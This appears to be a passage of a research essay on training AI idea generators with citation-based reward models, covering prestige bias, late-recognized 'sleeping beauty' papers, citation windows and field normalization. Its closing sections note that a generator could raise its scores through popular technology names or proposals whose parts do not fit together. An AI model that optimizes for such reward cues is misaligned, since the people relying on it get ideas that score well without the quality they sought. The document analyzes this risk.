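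The other two thirds or more depend on things that can be predicted from the text, including fame. Consider two topics in the same arXiv subcategory whose papers are equally good and would each get 68 citations without the help of prestige. Suppose 40% of the papers on the first topic, but only 5% of those on the second, come from groups whose prestige brings each paper 24 extra citations, the gain that Azoulay and colleagues found for recent papers. The first topic will average 77.6 citations and the second 69.2. A model that never sees an author's name will still learn to predict about 12% more citations for the first topic, and training on more data will reinforce that prediction.

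Price's rule works the same way. It adds a lot of variation between two identical papers, but on average each still gets half the citations. If one starts with three citations from its authors' friends and the other with none, and a = 1, the first gets 80% of all later citations on average. Head starts like this only add noise to the reward model's training data if they go to papers at random, but if they go mostly to papers on certain topics or written in a certain way, the model learns to favor those topics and that style.

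A paper's style could reveal quite a lot about the fame of the group that wrote it. Large companies and well-known laboratories often name their systems, report experiments that need expensive hardware and refer to their own earlier models. Tong and colleagues control for author and institution, but this doesn't rule out that the judge uses such cues.

A possible remedy is to give the reward model information about the authors during training, then hide it or set it to the same value for every idea when scoring. The model could then attribute some of the citations to the authors instead of the topic. Search engines use a similar method to correct for people's tendency to click on the top results. But this remedy only corrects for the kinds of fame that the developers measure, and it fails when nearly everyone working on a topic is famous, because the model then has too few papers by lesser-known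 authors to compare with.

The link the model would learn between prestige and citations is partly justified, because prestigious groups often have better equipment and more helpful colleagues, and papers that benefit from these may deserve their extra citations. But the model would predict the same citations for a new idea that merely reads like such a group's work, without any of those resources behind it.

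## Papers recognized decades late

Under Price's rule, papers that start slowly tend to stay behind, because new citations go mostly to papers that already have some. But a few papers collect hardly any citations for years or decades and then suddenly collect a great many. Bibliometricians call these papers "sleeping beauties" and use "awakening" for the year when their citations take off. A reward model trained on early citations would have scored these papers low.

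### Why recognition came late

The most famous example is a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, known as EPR. It argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. The theory predicts that measurements on two particles with a shared past stay linked however far apart the particles are, and Einstein thought unknown "hidden variables" must explain the link. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, recounts that physicists debated the paper from the start but seldom cited it, because nobody could test it. John Bell derived testable predictions in 1964, and advances in laser physics made conclusive experiments possible in the early 1980s. The essay dates the surge in citations to the late 1980s, while Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, date the awakening to 1994.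 The experiments went against the hidden variables Einstein had in mind, so EPR's late citations are due more to the good question it raised than to the answer it gave.

Other papers were recognized only after later work showed why they mattered. Osamu Shimomura first reported green fluorescent protein, which makes certain jellyfish glow, in 1962, and later said he had known of no use for it. In 1994 Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that the protein could serve as a marker inside living organisms. They cited Shimomura, and his papers then became widely cited. Peyton Rous reported in 1911 that a filtered extract from a chicken's tumor gave healthy chickens cancer. Few researchers saw the importance of this finding until the 1950s, after others had isolated a mouse leukemia virus.

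Luck can also affect when a paper is recognized. The most extreme case in van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) is a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. The physicist Joseph Polchinski was the first to cite it, after rediscovering the phenomenon it described. A colleague had remembered the paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

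In all of these cases, recognition depended on later events that could not have appeared in the original text. For example, a model reading the EPR abstract in 1935 could not have predicted the invention of lasers.

### Two ways to measure the delay

Van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping beauty", defined it by three quantities. The depth of sleep is the average number of citations a year during the quiet period, at most one for a deep sleep and between one and two for a lighter one. The length of sleep is how long that period lasts, which he varied from five to ten years. The awake intensity is the number of citations in the next four years, for which he set a minimum of 21. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and a paper can miss the definition by one citation.

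Ke and colleagues wanted a measure without cut-offs and proposed the beauty coefficient. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its publication year to the year in which it received the most citations:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = tₘ

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, tₘ is the peak year, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t. Each year adds the gap between the line and the actual citations, divided by cₜ to shrink the gap in years when the paper already had citations. The "max" prevents division by zero.

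Suppose four papers each have no citations in their publication year and peak at 12 citations in year 4. For all four, the straight line from the publication-year count to the peak has the yearly values 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

| Yearly citations | Gap divided by max(1, citations) | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 0 | 18 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 0, 0.5, 2, 3.5, 0 | 6 |
| 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
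| 0, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0, −0.67, −0.40, −0.18, 0 | −1.25 |

Two citations a year in the quiet period cut the coefficient from 18 to 6. If a paper has no citations before its peak, the sum simplifies to c × (tₘ − 1)/2, where c is the number of citations in the peak year. A paper with 100 citations in year 50 and none before would score 2,450, slightly more than the EPR paper.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers in the Web of Science, a citation database, with citations from 1900 to 2011. EPR came 14th. These are some of the 15 highest scores:

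| Paper | Published | Awakening | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson, on lines and planes of closest fit | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson, on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Freundlich's work became relevant to water purification, and work on graphitic oxide became relevant to making graphene. But 13 of the top 15 papers began to be cited heavily between 1994 and 2007, which is unlikely if each was rediscovered separately. Several are about surfaces and tiny particles, so a single boom in materials research probably explains some of the late citations. The growth of the scientific literature must also have helped, because more papers were available to cite the older work.

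A paper can also have a high coefficient even if researchers were already using its ideas. Pearson's paper introduced principal component analysis, a method for summarizing large datasets. According to an essay in Works in Progress, every basic statistics course already taught the method by 2002, when citations to the paper took off, possibly because one study happened to cite it and others followed. Ronald Fisher's exact test (1922) and the Monte Carlo method (1949) have similar histories. Scientists used them for decades without citing the original papers, which is the obliteration by incorporation described earlier.

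### The dispute over rarity

Estimates of how common sleeping beauties are differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Among roughly one million articles from 1988, Van Raan found 41 that slept deeply for ten years and then received 21 to 30 citations in the next four years. Including his categories of lighter sleep and stronger awakening brings the total to 359, or about 0.04% of the articles. According to a formula he fitted to his counts, doubling the length of the sleep makes such papers about 6.5 times rarer, and doubling the citation rate after awakening makes them nearly 100 times rarer.

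Van Raan's later study of physics, chemistry and engineering, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), counted 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. That figure understates how many were eventually recognized, because a paper that took off in its twelfth year would not count. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used a less strict definition and put the chance of later recognition at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years.

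Eugene Garfield collected examples of delayed recognition in the 1980s. By 2004 he had coauthored an article with Wolfgang Glänzel called "The myth of delayed recognition". His first paper on the subject, from 1980, had only 10 citations by then. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that it gained 20 more in the four years up to 2010 and presents it as a case of delayed recognition, although five citations a year is still few.

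Ke and colleagues dispute that sleeping beauties are exceptional, because they found that beauty coefficients form a continuous range with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleepers. To check whether chance could explain the high values, they shuffled the citations in a dataset of physics papers while keeping their order in time. The highest coefficient in the shuffled data was about 30, while one real paper scored 1,722. A simulation of cumulative advantage based on Price's rule also fell well short of the real values, so neither chance nor cumulative advantage can explain the extreme cases.

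Because the coefficient is continuous, any estimate of how common sleepers are depends on the chosen cut-off, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) uses the top 0.1% of papers and concludes that sleepers are ten times as common as Glänzel and Garfield suggested. According to Works in Progress, the same data raise van Raan's estimate at least 100-fold, from 0.01% to about 1%.

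The larger figure is too high. The top 1% of papers have coefficients of about 33 or more. By the simplified formula, a paper with no citations for 29 years and three in its thirtieth scores 43.5, well above that threshold, but few people would call that a rediscovery. Van Raan's definition, however, excludes any paper that slept for longer than ten years. The number of papers that researchers neglected for a long time and then found important is probably between the two estimates, and small either way.

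Subfields of physics, chemistry and mathematics stand out among the top 0.1% in Ke and colleagues' data, although medicine and statistics are also prominent. The category that includes *Nature* and *Science* ranks third, so publishing in a prominent journal doesn't prevent a long delay. Large fields have an advantage because the ranking is based on each field's share of the sleepers, so it is weak evidence of the chance that a given chemistry paper is one. Ke and colleagues also found examples in the social sciences, where earlier researchers had reported none. One is Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network, which became a standard test case when network science grew rapidly about 30 years later.

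Late recognition often comes from another discipline. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. Counting citations only within a closed set of papers can therefore miss late recognition altogether. Three *Physical Review* papers ranked near the top when Ke and colleagues counted citations across the Web of Science, but not when they counted only citations from the same publisher's journals. This could matter for MIRAI, which counts only citations between arXiv papers.

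### New combinations take longer

Papers recognized decades late are too rare to affect much of a reward model's training data. Shorter delays could do more harm if they affected a whole class of papers, and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers as a class are recognized late.

*Bias against novelty in science*, a summary by the think tank Bruegel, describes a study that treats research as combining existing knowledge. The researchers count a paper as novel if its references include a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they give more difficult combinations a higher score. For example, a paper on ant colonies might be the first to cite a journal about insects alongside one about telephone networks. They scored every research article from 2001 in the Web of Science.

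*Bias against novelty in science* (2016), a post on the LSE Impact of Social Sciences blog, reports that novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but less likely to be among them when only the first few years of citations were counted. The delay was longest for moderately novel papers, which had a significantly higher chance of being top-cited only when citations were counted over at least nine years. Standard indicators typically use two or three years.

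Wang and colleagues suggest that recognition is delayed because scientists who work within the established approach may resist a new one, and because researchers need time to absorb an unfamiliar combination into follow-on work. The choice of journal may also contribute. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor than comparable papers did, and Traag's comparison of preprints with published versions suggests that the journal itself affects citations. If so, low visibility causes part of the slow start, and publishing the same papers in better-known journals would reduce it.

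Pairs of journals are a crude measure of novelty, because a trivial paper can cite an odd journal in passing and a brilliant one can cite only the usual journals. These errors probably weaken the measured relation between novelty and delay more than they create it, since random mistakes in scoring novelty would not by themselves make papers gather citations slowly at first and succeed later. But all the articles are from one year, and the pattern could differ in fields where preprints now spread within days.

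Wang and colleagues describe novel research as "high risk/high gain", with more failures as well as more successes. Counting citations over a longer window can reveal the successes, but not every unusual idea is a good one.

### Choosing a citation window

The citation window can change a label. Suppose two papers appear in the same month. One is conventional and gets most of its citations early, while the other makes a new combination and gains citations slowly. The last row applies the pairing rule of Tong and colleagues, which requires a lead of at least 8 citations and 30%.

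| Years since publication | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional paper, total citations | 10 | 30 | 38 | 41 | 43 |
| Novel paper, total citations | 0 | 3 | 14 | 36 | 65 |
| Preferred paper | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional | No pair | Novel |

A reward model would learn to prefer the conventional paper with any citation window up to five years. With a seven-year window, the pair would drop out of the data because the counts are too close. The model would learn to prefer the other paper only with the nine-year window.

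A longer citation window would catch more of these papers but exclude recent ones, because a label that needs n years of citations can only come from papers at least n years old. In 2026, a nine-year window would exclude every paper after 2017, and a 59-year window, long enough for EPR to awaken, would exclude everything after 1967. A model trained on such old papers would learn what made research influential then, but nothing about current problems and methods. This would be a serious flaw in a model meant to judge new ideas, particularly in a fast-moving subject like machine learning.

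Research evaluation has the same problem. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) says that evaluators normally count citations over windows of up to three or five years, partly because they want to know about recent work. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes the choice of window as a trade-off between accuracy and timeliness, and reports that several studies found short windows adequate. In one of them, on British research in the life and physical sciences, citations after one year correlated strongly with citations after ten. However, that result was for groups of papers and, as with the British departments, agreement is probably weaker for the single papers a reward model learns from.

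*Qualifying threshold of take off stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (2019) cites earlier work showing that papers in mathematics and the social sciences take much longer to gain recognition than papers in biomedicine, so a short citation window suits biomedicine better.

How much a longer citation window would help depends on the cause of the delay. It would do little for papers like EPR. Their labels would be right, but a model could not learn to predict the late citations because their cause is not in the text. A longer window would help more with delays that recur across many papers, such as those Wang and colleagues found. If papers with unusual combinations are regularly cited little at first and heavily later, a model could learn this from abstracts, provided that its labels cover enough years to include the later citations.

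### The windows real systems use

None of the three systems has a window of nine years for all its papers, and only one has a fixed window at all.

| System | What it is meant to predict | Time the training papers had to collect citations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge (Tong and colleagues) | Expected citations over all future years | From about 1 year to about 30 |
| Reward model of Kale and colleagues | Citations per year of age | From about 1 year to 16 |
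| MIRAI (Li and Jacobson) | Citations after each of the first five years | 1 to 5 years |

Tong and colleagues define impact without a time limit but say that in practice they use a finite number of years. That number depends on when a paper came out. The judge would have learned to prefer the novel paper in the example above if both papers had appeared in 2016, but the conventional one if they had appeared in 2022. The judge's training data include publication dates, so it could in principle learn that the answer depends on the age of the pair. But the prompt for scoring the thinker's ideas contains no dates, so it doesn't specify whether the judge should predict citations after one year or after twenty.

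The judge's test on papers from 2025 cannot reveal a bias against papers that are slow to gain citations, because the test papers had at most 19 months to collect them. A judge that undervalued every such paper would score no lower on this test, and might score higher.

Kale and colleagues left out papers published after 2024 because a recent paper can have few citations simply for lack of time. The newest papers they kept had about 15 months to collect citations. Dividing citations by a paper's age doesn't correct for a slow start. After three years, the conventional paper in the example averages 10 citations a year, which puts it in the "medium" class, and the novel one averages 1, which is "low". After nine years, the conventional paper averages about 4.8 and is "low", while the novel one averages about 7.2 and is "medium".

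MIRAI's fixed five-year window would always favor the conventional paper in the example. Li and Jacobson describe their choice as a compromise between short horizons, which let recent papers contribute to training, and long ones, which measure influence more stably. The model they tested on papers from early 2021 got most of its five-year labels from papers published between 2013 and 2015. Papers from the year before April 2020 contributed only their first-year citations, so the model learned about the newest topics only from how quickly they were cited. If Li and Jacobson use the same scheme with their 2026 data, most of the five-year labels will come from papers published from 2018 to 2020, before chatbots based on large language models were widely used.

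Tong and colleagues suggest modeling how citations develop over time as a remedy, but this would be difficult for papers recognized late, which need it most. Ke and colleagues note that existing models of citation growth all favor papers that gain citations early, so they cannot predict delayed recognition. A forecast based on a paper's first few citations would undervalue late-recognized papers, just as a short citation window does.

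Adding longer horizons to MIRAI's scheme looks more promising. The network already learns several horizons at once, so older arXiv papers could supply 10- or 15-year labels while recent papers still supplied the short-term labels. Comparing the 2-year and 15-year predictions for the same abstract would show whether the model had learned that some kinds of work start slowly. The long-term predictions would still depend on what happened to papers from 2011 or earlier, and new ideas in today's fields may not take as long to catch on.

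## Field size and field normalization

A paper's citation label also depends on its field. A large field has more researchers to cite its papers, but it also has more papers sharing those citations, so they don't get more citations on average than papers in a small field.

### Why averages differ between fields

Every citation a paper receives is an entry in another paper's reference list. Within one field, therefore,

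average citations per paper = r × (number of citing papers / number of cited papers)

where r is the average number of references that a new paper makes to the field's recent papers, meaning those still inside the citation window.

Suppose each paper in a field cites 10 of the field's papers from the previous two years. A field that publishes 1,000 papers a year then makes 10,000 such citations a year, spread over 2,000 papers, for an average of 5 each. A field that publishes 100,000 papers a year makes a million such citations, spread over 200,000 papers, and the average is still 5.

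Growth does change the average. If the field grows by 25% a year, the previous two years' output is 1.44 times this year's, so each paper gets 6.9 citations a year instead of 5. In a topic that doubles every year, each paper gets 13.3. Papers on a booming topic can therefore collect well over twice as many citations as equally good papers on a stable one, and the advantage disappears when the boom ends. ArXiv has grown quickly enough for this to matter. Li and Jacobson note that it took eight years to grow from one million papers to two million and four more to reach three million.

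*The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations* (Kim, Adolph and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for four broad fields, counting only citations from the same field.

| Field | Articles, 1996–2014 | Average citations within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 3,961,905 | 3.40 |
| Social sciences | 851,893 | 1.66 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 1,174,541 | 1.40 |
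| Humanities | 369,712 | 0.24 |

Mathematics and computer science produced 38% more articles than the social sciences but received fewer citations per article. Shorter reference lists probably explain much of the difference. *Characterizing in-text citations in scientific articles* (2017) compared five broad areas and found that papers in mathematics and computer science had the fewest references.

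The same comparison found that papers in the social sciences and humanities, taken together, were among those with the most references. Yet humanities articles average only 0.24 citations, probably because humanities scholars mostly cite books and older works, which adds nothing to the counts of recent articles. MIRAI's labels have a similar gap because they include only citations from other arXiv papers. If half of the papers that cite a field's work never appear on arXiv, the labels miss about half of that field's citations.

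Reference habits also change over time. *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time* (2008) found that longer reference lists contributed more than anything else to the rise in journals' average citations between 1994 and 2005. Steady growth in the number of papers raises the average, but growth has to accelerate to keep raising it.

### The most cited papers

Field size affects how many citations the most successful papers get. Suppose citation counts are lognormal with σ = 1.2, close to the spread that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano found, and that papers average 10 citations in both a small field of 1,000 papers and a large field of 100,000. In a field of N papers, roughly 1/N of the distribution lies above the top paper. This puts the top paper 3.09 standard deviations above the mean of log citations in the small field and 4.26 in the large one. The top paper in the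 large field therefore gets e^(1.2 × 1.17), or about 4, times as many citations as the top paper in the small field, around 800 compared with 200. The median paper gets about 5 in both.

The most cited papers across all fields will come mostly from large fields, even if no field has a higher average. MIRAI lists the 20 recent papers with the highest predicted citations, and all of them are about AI. Field size can explain only a little of this. Even if half of all new arXiv papers were about AI, a predictor that treated all topics alike would produce an all-AI list about once in a million tries. The predictor evidently predicts more citations per paper for AI than for other topics.

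### Attention in very large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that researchers in large fields spread their citations differently from those in small fields, contrary to the assumption in the lognormal example. They analyzed 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014 across the 241 subjects in the Web of Science. For each subject and year, they counted the citations that papers received from new papers in the same subject.

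Their most detailed example is electrical and electronic engineering, which grew tenfold.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% |

In the lognormal example, the top 1% of papers would get about 13% of citations at any field size, so having more papers doesn't by itself explain the rise.

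The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most cited papers in each subject and compared each year's ranking with the next. The estimated correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top 1% of papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just below them received about 17% fewer.

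In large fields, new papers rarely reach the top 0.1% by citations, and those that do get there quickly. For papers published in 1980, the median time to reach the top 0.1% was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers and less than one year in a subject with 100,000. This partly makes up for short citation windows, because a one-year label would catch most of the eventual successes in a large field. But Chu and Evans count a paper as successful if it reaches the top 0.1% for even a single year, so papers that are only briefly popular also count.

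They also measured disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing its references, as if it had replaced them. About 49% of papers score above zero when a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

Chu and Evans propose two reasons for these patterns. First, readers and reviewers with too much to read understand a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors frame their work around those papers and add to their citations. Second, new ideas compete for attention. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where a single grain can set off an avalanche when grains fall slowly, but many small slides interfere with one another when grains fall quickly.

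If the first explanation is right, a reward model trained on papers from a large field would learn to favor abstracts that mention a well-known method or problem. This would help it predict citations, but it would give low scores to ideas that don't fit an existing framework, for the same reason that human readers overlook them.

### How much is due to size

Fields get older as they grow, so their famous papers might become entrenched because of age rather than size. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, say they cannot rule this out directly. They repeated the top-50 analysis, adjusting for the year and for fixed differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers still raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. A hundredfold increase would add 0.18, less than half the 0.49 difference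 between the unadjusted estimates of 0.25 and 0.74.

A better test followed the same authors as electrical engineering grew. When the field was ten times larger, a given author's citation was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The field's current size mattered much more than its size when an author first published. This suggests that researchers change what they cite as their field grows, and that the shift isn't just due to newcomers with different habits.

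The top-50 measure also has a statistical weakness. The 50 most cited papers are 5% of a year's output in a small field but 0.05% in a large one, so they have much higher counts in the large field. Papers with 5 and 6 citations this year can easily swap places next year by chance, but papers with 500 and 600 almost never will. This must account for some of the added stability in large fields. The disruption measure has a comparable problem, because someone citing a paper with 60 references is more likely to also cite one of those references than someone citing a paper with 10.

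Kim and colleagues show that measures of inequality also depend on the total numbers of papers and citations. They simulated fields in which a paper in the top 1% was always 64 times as likely to attract a citation as one in the bottom 70%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single paper has them all, fell as papers and citations increased, although it should have stayed flat.

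This bias works in Chu and Evans's favor, since they found higher Gini coefficients in larger fields. However, after Kim and colleagues corrected for the bias in real data, citation inequality was largely stable from 1996 to 2014, although all four fields grew. Kim and colleagues counted only citations within two years of publication, while Chu and Evans included citations to papers of any age. The two results are therefore compatible if old classics take a larger share of all citations than before, while citations among new papers are about as unequal as they were, which may be the case.

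A large field may still be progressing even if its most cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans note that the same article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet few people would call the field stagnant. That article describes a way to measure small amounts of protein, and researchers may keep citing a laboratory method for decades while their ideas change.

### Dividing by the average or ranking

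Dividing a paper's citation count by its field's average can greatly change its standing. With the averages in Kim and colleagues' table as a rough baseline, a paper with one citation after two years would score 0.3 in health and 4.2 in the humanities.

Field averages are sensitive to outliers. If a subfield's 200 papers average 5 citations, and one of them becomes a standard tool and gains another 2,000, the average rises to 15 and every other paper's normalized score falls by two thirds. Kim and colleagues dropped one 2004 article from their data on mathematics and computer science because its citation count was so unusual. Taking logarithms of citation counts before averaging, as Thelwall and colleagues did for the British articles, greatly reduces this problem.

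Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average also assumes that a given score is equally rare in every field. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) claimed that this is true, because citation distributions in all fields have the same shape once the averages match. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested this on a large scale and concluded that making the claim for all fields was "not warranted". Many fields have fairly similar distributions, but they found quite a few exceptions.

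The exceptions could matter most for the papers that a generator would be trained to imitate. In a lognormal field with σ = 1.0, about 0.25% of papers have at least ten times the field's average number of citations, compared with about 0.95% in a field with σ = 1.4. Even after normalization, a training set of papers that score 10 or more would therefore include almost four times as many examples from the second field, relative to field size.

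Percentile normalization avoids this by ranking each paper within its field and year. Each field then has the same share of its papers in the top 1%, and one extreme paper shifts the others by at most one place. But percentiles discard the size of the gaps between citation counts, and they distinguish poorly between papers in fields with few citations. If humanities articles average 0.24 citations, then at least 76% have none and share the bottom rank.

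### How wide a field should be

Both methods compare a paper with others in its field, so the result depends on how the field is defined. Suppose a paper about reasoning in language models has 30 citations, and the averages for three possible comparison groups are as follows.

| Comparison group | Average citations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 10 | 3.0 |
| Research on language processing | 20 | 1.5 |
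| Research on reasoning in language models | 40 | 0.75 |

The same paper can be outstanding in a broad field and below average in a narrow one. If all of science is treated as a single field, normalization has no effect, and if every paper is its own field, every paper scores exactly 1. No field size in between is simply correct, because researchers may crowd into a topic for good reasons or bad ones. Narrow fields remove the advantage of a fashionable topic, but they also remove the credit for choosing an important problem.

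For an idea generator, I would still favor normalizing citation counts within narrow fields. Choosing an important problem is part of having a good idea, but researchers can judge a problem's importance for themselves, and they usually know which topics are popular. They need more help telling good proposals on a topic from bad ones. A field can be too narrow, though, because the average of a dozen papers is very noisy.

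### What each system leaves in

The three systems correct for field differences to very different degrees.

Tong and colleagues do the most to control for field, by pairing papers from the same arXiv subcategory. A judge trained this way is not directly rewarded for learning that computer vision papers have more citations than algebraic geometry papers. But subcategories are broad, and they acknowledge that finer groups might improve the pairs. In one example, the judge compares two papers published a week apart, one introducing a reinforcement learning algorithm and the other a method for generating training instructions from text. The judge correctly predicts that the first has more citations, partly because of "the more enduring nature of optimization algorithms". This reason is about the topic and would apply equally to a poor paper on optimization.

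Requiring the preferred paper to lead by at least 8 citations brings back some of the field differences that pairing removes. Under the lognormal model with σ = 1.2, about 69% of papers in a subcategory that averages 30 citations have at least 8, compared with about 8% in one that averages 3. The judge therefore gets fewer examples of good work from subcategories with few citations. Requiring a percentile gap instead would treat subcategories more evenly, but in those with few citations it would also admit pairs separated by only one or two citations.

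Kale and colleagues use uniform cut-offs, which favor branches of computer science that have long reference lists or are growing quickly. Their data also include interdisciplinary papers, so a paper on medical imaging may benefit because health researchers cite more papers. Dividing citation counts by age does not correct for these differences. The fixed research goal stops the generator from switching to a popular problem, but the reward model still learned which methods are popular from labels that favor growing areas.

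MIRAI uses raw citation counts, with no adjustment for field. It doesn't choose between a mathematics idea and a computer science idea, because both source papers for a proposal come from the same field. But the fields are as broad as "computer science", so the counts can still favor fashionable topics within a field.

Li and Jacobson also report that MIRAI's accuracy declined for papers from 2020 to 2023. Accuracy stayed stable in computer science but fell in physics and mathematics, whose shares of arXiv submissions had shrunk. They attribute the decline to a growing mismatch between training and test papers. Whatever the cause, rankings of physics or mathematics ideas deserve less trust than rankings of computer science ideas.

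Normalization is possible without the coarse field labels that Li and Jacobson object to. Since MIRAI already converts each abstract into a vector, it could find the few hundred papers closest to a proposal and subtract their average predicted score from the proposal's. A proposal would then score well only if its predicted score was above the average for similar papers. This would need testing, because the remaining differences may be too small to predict reliably.

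### AI use and the range of topics

Citation rewards could add to a narrowing of research that AI tools may already be causing. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) compared natural science papers that used AI with those that didn't. It reported that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while the range of topics studied narrowed.

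The comparison is observational, so it is hard to tell how much of this AI caused. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. AI methods also work best where data are plentiful, so researchers who already worked on well-studied topics had more reason to use them, and some of the narrowness may have existed before they did.

If AI tools do draw researchers to topics with plenty of data, those topics would grow faster than others, and that growth alone would bring their papers more citations. A reward model trained on these citations would learn to score ideas on those topics higher, whether or not the work on them had improved.

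## What a generator trained on predicted citations would favor

A generator learns only what raises its reward model's scores, so research on models that predict citations is the best available guide to what it would probably favor. Those models' scores depend on what a paper is about and on features that make it easy to find.

### What citation predictors respond to

In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, summarize computer science papers in three sentences. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which match a recognizable concept. They then trained a decision tree on these features to predict whether a paper was in the top or bottom quarter by five-year citations.

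The tree was right 65% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% by guessing. This accuracy is modest given that the test left out the middle half of the papers. Two kinds of feature were important in all three setups. One responded to surveys and literature reviews, which tend to have more citations. The other responded to names, mostly of technologies, and in one setup specifically to popular ones such as big data and cloud computing. A third group concerned academic jargon and was hard to interpret. Features for randomized trials and statistical terms helped predict the prestige of a paper's journal but were not among the main features for citations.

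McCoubrey and colleagues think surveys and papers that name a technology attract citations because they are easier to discover. Someone searching for "cloud computing" finds papers that use the phrase. If they are right, these features indicate how visible a paper is, although a good survey is also useful to its readers.

In *ForeCite*, Hull and Bihlo (2025) trained models to predict citation rates from the full text of biomedical papers. The best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the actual rates. Hull and Bihlo also found that the words that affected the predictions most were mainly in the title and abstract. Stock phrases such as "In this article we" lowered the prediction, while words that introduce new information, such as "moreover", often raised it.

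Removing the title or the abstract made little difference, however. One model's correlation fell from 0.787 to 0.782 without titles and to 0.777 without abstracts. Hull and Bihlo suggest that their models may therefore be able to use the research itself. They may be right, but the models could also have relied on the topic, which the body of a paper repeats many times, or on the journal's name, which some of the texts included. A reward model for new ideas has no body text to score, only a title and abstract or a short description, which are the easiest parts of a paper to rewrite.

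Changing one input at a time shows more directly what a predictor uses. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 computer science papers and a predictor that combines a paper's text with its authors, venue, references and date. Changing the venue affected the predictions most, and changing the authors affected them much less. Removing content or swapping the topic also had a large effect, but shuffling the sentences had a small one. The sample is tiny, but the last result suggests that the predictor responds more to what an abstract mentions than to whether one step follows from another. If so, a generator could earn a high score for a proposal whose parts don't fit together.

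Language models also retain some information about which papers are famous. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers. The models' recall of a paper had a correlation of only 0.15 with its citation count, and questions about authors were the most informative. A model can't recall an unpublished idea, but an idea that builds on a famous group's method might still benefit from what the model retains about that group.

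Many of these cues disappear when all the papers are about the same narrow topic. In a small informal experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were asked to rank 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they had gained citations. Using only a summary of each paper's core idea, all three did badly with every prompt. When Gemini was given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.53 with the real one. The judge built by Tong and colleagues did much better on pairs of papers on similar topics, but those pairs came from a wider range of subjects. The 38-paper task is closer to what a reward model has to do when it compares several ideas for the same study.

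### Methods, tools and promotional wording

The ideas a citation reward favors also depend on which kinds of papers are cited most. In 2014 the journal *Nature* listed the 100 most cited papers of all time. Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on a method for measuring protein came first, and the great majority of the others also described laboratory methods or software. The paper that reported the structure of DNA did not make the list. In *Nature*'s similar 2025 list for the twenty-first century, first place went to a 2016 paper by Microsoft researchers on residual networks, a design that makes very deep neural networks easier to train.

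Methods papers tend to be cited more than discoveries because a method can serve thousands of people who work on different questions, while a discovery matters to people who work on the same one. A generator that learned this pattern would propose tools where a human researcher might have proposed an experiment to settle a disputed fact.

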